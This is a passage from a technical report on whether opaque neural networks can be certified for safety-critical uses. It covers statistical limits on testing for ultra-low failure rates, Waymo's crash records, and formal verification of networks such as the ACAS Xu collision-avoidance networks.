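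An assessor reading the pedestrian detector might likewise find a rule that raises the score near the white stripes of a crossing. People cross there, so the rule would improve the test results, but the detector might miss someone who crosses elsewhere. The carmaker could require that the score not depend on road markings. An assessor could check a readable detector against that requirement even though nobody has defined a pedestrian.

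But reading only exposes cues that look wrong. Creel discusses formulas that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some count previous arrests, which looks reasonable to a reader, but the police may be more likely to arrest members of one racial group than another for the same offence. Only someone who knows how the data arose would notice. Similarly, an assessor who found no bad rules in the pedestrian detector would still not know whether its rules were enough to find every pedestrian. Reading could give an authority good reasons to reject the detector, but much weaker reasons to approve it.

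### Landgrebe's argument

Landgrebe, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, believes that opacity rules out certification, at least for systems that are neural networks from end to end. To him, explaining a system means giving an exact or nearly exact causal account of how it turns inputs into outputs, as Maxwell's equations do for electromagnetic fields. People can only understand models with very few variables, so he concludes that nobody can give such an account of a network with millions of interacting parameters. Methods presented as explaining networks instead offer an "interpretation", which gives users a subjective sense of what the model is doing. He thinks this is useless for technical systems such as pacemakers.

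Landgrebe proposes combining neural networks with logic. In his example, a chatbot for an electricity company first translates a customer's sentence into logical formulas, possibly using learned models. A theorem prover then works out what the customer wants, such as cancelling a contract, and a set of rules carries out the request. Sentences the system cannot translate go to a human. He argues that engineers can specify and systematically test such a system because its last steps are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result.

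Both designs are deterministic if the network's weights are fixed. The logical steps have an advantage because people wrote them to follow stated rules, so a tester knows the right result.

The design also depends on translating the input into formulas correctly. Landgrebe says that the last steps guarantee a certifiable system "so long as the translations" are correct. A car would have to translate an image into the statement "there is a pedestrian ahead". If the detector misses the pedestrian, a certified rule that brakes for pedestrians won't stop the car. The chatbot can pass a sentence it can't translate on to a human, but a detector may give no sign that it has missed someone.

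Landgrebe's own examples suggest that certification does not depend on explaining how a system works. He says engineers cannot model exactly how lift works, and aircraft are safe because people can specify and test them and set the conditions in which they may fly. He also allows that a learned model may be certifiable in factory quality control, where deterministic laws dominate and nearly exact models are possible. The factory model may be no easier to interpret than other networks, but engineers know far more precisely what it should do.

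If certification required explanation in Landgrebe's sense, many of the simple models that people propose as replacements would fail along with the network, because they are also learned from data. Landgrebe says that even a regression with few variables allows only an interpretation, because removing one variable changes the apparent importance of the others. His argument therefore supports hand-written logic much more than the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

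### Authorities license people without reading them

Regulators license pilots even though human decision-making is opaque, so opacity alone does not rule out approval. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make a more general version of this argument. Discussing decisions such as bail, parole and loans, they argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A loan officer's stated reasons for refusing an applicant may leave out the applicant's untidy clothes, and the officer may not know that the clothes mattered. Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation, but they think it should resemble the reasons humans give for their decisions rather than describe the system's internal workings.

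Søgaard goes further and argues that networks are in practice less opaque than people. A computer can print every calculation in a network, and a developer can store its whole training history. No one can do either for a doctor who associates bushy eyebrows with sleep apnoea because all her earlier patients with the condition happened to have them.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects an objection that rests on two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard, and describes two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. For licensing, the second premise is the weak one, since an authority may have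 other evidence about people that it lacks about networks.

Much of that evidence comes from what people have in common. A flight test covers only a few hours, but the examiner already knows that a candidate who can recognise a runway in the morning will recognise it in the afternoon, and that tiredness and thick cloud cause trouble in familiar ways. Networks can fail in ways that this knowledge does not cover. Landgrebe cites an experiment in which adding the same small disturbance to every picture made image networks mistake a sock for an elephant and a whale for a bird. In another, researchers kept the content recognisable but changed surface features such as colour, and found performance gaps of up to 28% between test sets. Engineers may learn the typical failures of a particular network, but retraining can change those failures.

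Authorities also have decades of accident reports about human pilots, so a new pilot's licence rests on much more than that pilot's own test. A new network has no such history. Identical copies across a fleet could build one quickly, but they would also share any fault.

The reply that pilots can be held responsible is weaker, because liability after an accident does not show beforehand that a pilot or a network is safe. A pilot can lose a licence, face prosecution or die in the crash, and so has strong reasons to be careful. A network has no such reasons, but its manufacturer can be liable.

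Driving examiners also have no written specification of what counts as a pedestrian. They assume that a learner can recognise one, whereas the developer of a network has to provide evidence that the network can.

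## What testing and service records can establish

A developer may be able to show that a network works without being able to explain how. People trust many things on their results alone, and enough good results might make up for the lack of a design review. This argument is the strongest reply to the second premise, and philosophers have developed it mainly for medicine.

### Trust without understanding

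Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser, though there is no settled explanation of why it works. Medical theories have often been wrong, so a treatment that makes sense in theory can still harm patients. London therefore gives carefully measured accuracy priority over explanation.

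In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma base a similar view on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The doctor does not have to follow the process. Evidence that it is reliable can come from checks on the program, robustness tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify acting on it.

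The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already works largely this way. Most AI devices reach the American market through its 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, the maker usually measures how often the software finds the disease and how often it raises a false alarm, and submits the results as evidence. The FDA does not require a model that people can read.

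Recalls are a partial check on this policy. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. These counts do not give a failure rate, because they leave out how often hospitals used each device and any faults that nobody noticed.

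One objection to trusting a record is that it is evidence only about cases similar to those it includes. A network that reads medical scans may do well in the hospitals that tested it and badly in one with different scanners. Drug trials have this weakness too, but the tablet sold is the same as the one tested, whereas developers often retrain networks after testing.

The other difficulty is how rare failures have to be. If a scan reader finds the disease in all 300 affected patients tested, its miss rate is probably below 1%, which may be good enough. A function at aviation's level A has to fail far less often.

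### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). An assessor who has seen no failures wants to know the highest rate that is still plausible. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

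The same rule works for miles, patients or emergencies in place of hours.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| A scan reader misses fewer than 1 case in 100 | 300 cases |
| A shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies | 30,000 emergencies |
| A driverless car kills no more often than US drivers did in 2013 | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft function fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

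Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The aviation figure is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why a limit this strict is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

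Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year from a different calculation, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it varies over a flight, testers need even more time.

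Littlewood and Strigini also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

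Another shortcut is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent, but without independence the chance of a wrong majority in a single hour could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 versions of one program written and running each on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for all versions, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. This is a serious problem for the runway-sign system described earlier, because a sign in thick fog is likely to be hard for both of its networks.

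Testing can be enough if a system acts rarely and engineers can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They add that such systems rarely control anything in real time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also holds that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

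### What carries the remaining weight

These calculations apply equally to neural networks and conventional software. Conventional autopilots, for example, entered service without 340,000 years of testing. The billion-hour figure itself excluded software faults, and aviation's software standard sets no numerical requirement for them. It calls instead for requirements, reviews, traceability and coverage. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason given in the 1985 edition, which is that the available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required.

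So assurance at the highest levels depends mostly on design review, but nobody has measured how much assurance design review can provide. Littlewood and Strigini believe that good practice and documentation "fall far short of providing the assurance needed". Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, still finds that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong.

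The record of conventional aircraft software is nevertheless very good. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats a 2011 finding that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under the standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 do not clearly contradict this, because the software that pushed the nose down did what its requirements specified. But they show that checking code against requirements will not catch a dangerous requirement.

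Flight software's service record is a good reason to trust the review process today, but it also came after certification, so the first authorities to approve such software did not have it. Authorities now considering neural networks are also deciding without such a record, and they cannot review a network's design the way they review conventional software.

### Confidence before the first test

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine a review with a test record, starting with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updating it as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion and sees T hours without failure should give only even odds that the next T hours will also be free of failure. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours without failure, the assessor must essentially have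 believed it before the testing began.

But few people can state their beliefs about every possible failure rate. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London later developed conservative Bayesian methods, which ask for much less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this software has no dangerous fault." The method then assumes the worst about the other 10%, a failure rate just above the permitted limit p, where a fault would be hardest to detect. After T hours without failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

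0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−pT)).

This reaches 95% when T is about 0.75/p, a quarter of the time required under the 3/T rule. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 2.9/p, so a weak prior opinion barely reduces the hours required. Even the confident assessor needs 750 million hours to support a rate of one failure per billion hours.

The source of the initial 90% matters in this method. An assessor can get it for the landing-gear warning by reading the code, but for the runway network, most of it would have to come from trust in the learning-assurance process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a process has succeeded in all of its n past uses, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. A success here is a product that reached the required reliability, and no airborne network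 has yet been in service long enough to count as one.

### The record on the road

Driverless cars have a far larger record than any network in aviation, and a less demanding target, since they are usually compared with human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

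The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the test fleet has no fatal crashes. To show that cars with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers are safer, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

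Waymo's robotaxis have since covered much of that distance. The company reports that they drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
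|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known, so they are slightly too narrow.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and cars that are often older than Waymo's, so a comparison with alert drivers in new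 cars would probably be less favourable to Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

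The study is only partly independent. Its mileage figures come from Waymo, which also quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading of research partners. The institute still criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for its competitors. The institute's president said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

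Neither source compares deaths alone, and Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. The national rate also includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is a rough guide to city streets. A large improvement would take fewer miles to confirm than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock considered. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 600 million miles would probably be enough.

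There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers in these cities, even though nobody can interpret the networks they rely on. Aviation's target is much harder to reach. At 25 miles per hour, 220.6 million miles takes about 8.8 million hours. That many hours without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in about three million hours, and the limit for an airliner is about 340 times stricter.

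### Updates and new places

These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's argument on the condition that neither the car nor the way it is driven changes. But carmakers often change their software, and under a strict reading, the count would go back to zero with every release.

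Developers of ordinary software can sometimes keep relying on a program's record after a change by showing that the change affects only one part of the program. Even then, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failure can rule that out. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so it is harder to argue that the old record still applies. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test them. This makes updates more orderly, but each new version still needs its own evidence.

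A company with a long series of safe releases has shown only that its process works, which doesn't establish that its next release is safe. The argument from n past successes applies here too, with n as the number of releases, and gives the same modest results.

New conditions have a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Waymo notes that none of its cities has significant snow, so its 220.6 million miles provide very little evidence about driving in a northern winter.

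### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify networks by sampling, without looking inside them. An authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions the certificate covers. The developer would then have to show that the network stays within that limit. For an automatic braking system, they suggest a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, divided among hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.

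The test program takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, the program can calculate the chance of a score high enough to cause an error. It repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

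The method uses the bell curve to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, and this reliance on the curve is also its main weakness. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, where a test on a few thousand scores cannot check the shape. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation because a model that fits common failures may not fit rare ones. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks. On a language model whose scores did not follow the curve, it was off by only 0.17 percentage points, but that is 1.7 million times the proposed limit.

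Levy and Perl say a developer can calculate in advance how many images a test needs by using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value. They do not give the number for their braking example. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images. A test that simply counts failures would need about 4.6 billion images without an error.

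The method also starts only from images that the network gets right. A pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear image is left out of the calculation, so the certificate would cover how well correct answers stay correct when the images are disturbed, but not how often the network is wrong before any disturbance. Levy and Perl say that the certificate does not cover conditions outside the agreed range and that a material update requires a new one. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it.

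## Proving properties of networks and of simpler models

No affordable test programme can show that a function fails less than once in a billion hours. A proof can rule out a failure for every input in a given set, including inputs too rare to turn up in testing. If engineers could prove enough about a network, they might not need to understand how it works internally.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output lacks the property. It may find one, prove that there is none, or stop without an answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

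### A case small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input and two units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1.

The query is whether y always stays at or below 1. The method that needs the least computation finds a range for each unit and adds the ranges. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but doesn't answer the query, because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

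Splitting the query into two cases answers it. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Networks are hard to verify because there can be so many cases to check. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, outputting 0, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. A verifier that tries them all has 1,024 cases to check for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

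Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying networks of this kind is *NP-complete*. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method can always find one quickly when it exists. Such a method would also solve the open problem of whether P equals NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, one unit can evaluate a clause:

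1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This gives 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A network that adds up k clauses can then reach an output of k only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and researchers have looked for a fast method for decades.

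This result concerns the worst case. The networks that engineers want to verify may be easier.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of that hope comes from aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners carry a system that warns of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them. A newer system, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, that gives advice on turning. Its developers computed the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware.

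One team trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the best is the one with the lowest score.

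Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any distance and angle, so a bad answer could lie between two tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, to search these gaps. It starts by treating the network as a set of linear equations and temporarily allows units to violate their on-or-off rule. It then corrects the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Often it needed to split only about a tenth of the units. On eight simple trial queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

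They then checked ten properties of the networks. The table gives seven of them, with the total time for the queries that Reluplex answered.

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| The same | "Clear" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
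| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Other aircraft far away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The two kinds of violation had different causes. In the last row, the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, the team decided that the property was wrong because it didn't describe the behavior they wanted. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear" may get the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away, and the team judged this acceptable.

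Verifiers have since become much faster. The ACAS Xu queries are now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. The benchmark covers the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 queries in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three verifiers answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Reluplex had found 36 violations, but it was tested on only some of the networks for three of the first four properties.

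None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide. In the third row of the table, for example, the proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn, at three degrees per second, would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof can rule out a network that gives absurd advice at these distances, but advice must come earlier to prevent a collision.

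Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether the advice prevents collisions. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran investigated this by analysing the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the advice of these early prototype networks led to a collision. Other engineers have proposed a hybrid design that keeps part of the lookup table as a fallback.

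### Bounding and branching

Most of the leading verifiers now avoid cases as long as they can. Where a unit's sum z may be negative or positive, they enclose its output between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. Straight lines are easy to add and to pass through the next layer, and they preserve the connection to the input. In the first example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for one unit and (1 − x)/2 for the other. They add up to exactly 1, which proves the property without any split.

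Lines are not always enough. Suppose the query is whether

g = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

stays at or below 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. It does, since g rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Separate ranges for the two units give a bound of 1. The best lines give 0.75, which is closer but still no proof. Now split at x = 0. For negative x both units are off and g is 0. For positive x the first unit is simply x, and the lower line (x − 0.5)/2 for the second gives g ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. One split has proved the property, although there were two units to split.

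In *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits a unit or a range of inputs and tries again on each part. Graphics processors can bound thousands of parts at once.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* that plain ranges scale to large networks but are loose, while bounds that relate each unit to the others are much tighter but take much more computation. They add that building tools that compute these bounds requires expertise in several fields, so most developers who need assured models still depend on testing.

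### What verifiers achieved in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because the people who propose the queries choose the networks, the properties and the time limits. Results vary between sets of queries, and each row below gives the best verifier's score on one set.

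| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The properties specified for controller networks are the most ambitious. Each query includes the motion of the controlled system, and the property must hold in every state within set limits. Proving such a property comes much closer to showing that a system is safe than proving any of the ten ACAS Xu properties, but the controlled systems have at most six state variables.

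Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that estimate from sensor readings how long an aircraft part will last. Some of its queries test whether the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings stay within theirs. Others test whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change. An engineer can write such requirements without knowing how the network works.

For the photo classifiers, the only property to verify is that the label stays the same after tiny changes to the pixels. The proposers removed the images that a simple method could verify, so this set is harder than average.

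### Scale

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out a query. But the queries about VGG-16 start with changes to a single pixel. The competition's object detector is a reduced version of YOLO that takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The runway network from Airbus and LMU Munich takes nearly 400 times as many input values as that detector. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that most research verifies simple architectures and tasks that do not reflect real models. A developer also has to repeat the verification whenever the model changes.

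Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. "Proved" means that the verifier showed that the network's answer is correct and stays correct when each colour value changes by up to the stated number of levels out of 255.

| Network | Allowed change | Correct | Proved | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
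|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 levels | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 levels | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these photographs right. With changes of two levels, the wider network is more accurate than the narrower one, but the verifier proves less about it and runs out of time twice as often. An engineer who needs proofs might reasonably choose the narrower network despite its lower accuracy.

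### Proofs about a different machine

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A computer that calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. Two chips that do the operations in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same network, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on either chip.

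Verifiers may also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error, which they said increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that the results are sound. VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because its tolerance for rounding meant that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Its judges now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample may still be valid on one machine but not on another.

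Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in 2025 that this can completely invalidate a proof. They built networks that detect details of the computer they run on, such as the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tried gave wrong results for these networks. Because the networks were designed to cause this failure, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary trained network would cause trouble. But it means that a developer has to prove properties of the network as it runs on the aircraft's computer, after the conversion described earlier, which Szász and his colleagues argue takes much more computation.

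Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers counted the answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 of these, and nnenum, another established tool, gave 58. The winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, and its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no equally simple way to check a claimed proof. The organisers eventually want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

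### Robust is not the same as safe

Many of the image queries concern *local robustness*, which means the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up or down by up to two levels, a single proof covers about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, far more than testing could cover.

The images covered by a proof about small pixel changes are also a tiny part of what a camera might see. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. Most are meaningless noise, but the rest include the same object from another angle, in the rain or half hidden behind a tree, and the proof does not cover those. One set of competition queries covers camera movement, but some of the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

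A more useful proof would cover every image from the operating domain, but someone would have to define that domain mathematically. Researchers have tried this for a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that represent other variation in the scene. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover a whole range of positions. The proof then depends on how well the second network imitates a real camera, and it doesn't cover a wet taxiway if that network never generates one. The certified runway network mentioned at the start of this report uses the geometry of the camera instead of a learned imitation, but someone must still show that the geometry describes real images well enough.

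### Trees and linear models

A single decision tree is easy to verify. Suppose a tree shuts down a boiler if the pressure is above 80 bar or the temperature is above 300 degrees, and otherwise lets it run. The requirement is to shut down whenever the pressure is above 70 bar and the temperature is above 280 degrees. Two of the tree's three leaves shut the boiler down, so only the third can violate the requirement. It does so at 75 bar and 290 degrees, for example, where the tree lets the boiler run but the requirement is to shut it down.

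The same check works on a tree of any size. Each leaf corresponds to a range for every input, so the verifier compares these ranges with the property one leaf at a time. A tree with 10,000 leaves needs 10,000 comparisons, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

A linear model needs only a formula. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the highest possible score is

b + Σ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ),

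because an input with a positive weight adds most at the top of its range, and one with a negative weight at the bottom. A person could not work through a model with 5,000 features by hand, but a computer can find its exact maximum in 5,000 steps.

Models whose output never falls when an input rises are even easier to check. The output's highest value over any set of input ranges occurs where every input is at its maximum, so running the model once is enough to find it. This also applies to neural networks constrained to behave this way.

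### Many trees at once

Developers often add up the outputs of hundreds of trees to get better accuracy. The sum is harder to check than any single tree. One tree may give its highest output only when the pressure is above 80, and another only when it is below 60. Adding their highest outputs then gives an upper bound that no input reaches. Finding the true maximum requires working out which leaves the same input can reach.

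Verifying tree ensembles is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the logic puzzle, even when every tree is small. A tree with at most three yes-or-no tests can evaluate a clause such as "A or B or not C", giving 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. With one tree for each of the puzzle's k clauses, the sum of the trees can reach k only if the puzzle has a solution. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, as many as the on-or-off combinations of 300 units in an ACAS Xu network.

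A few trees are still manageable. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, and a computer can check them all.

### The cost of an explanation

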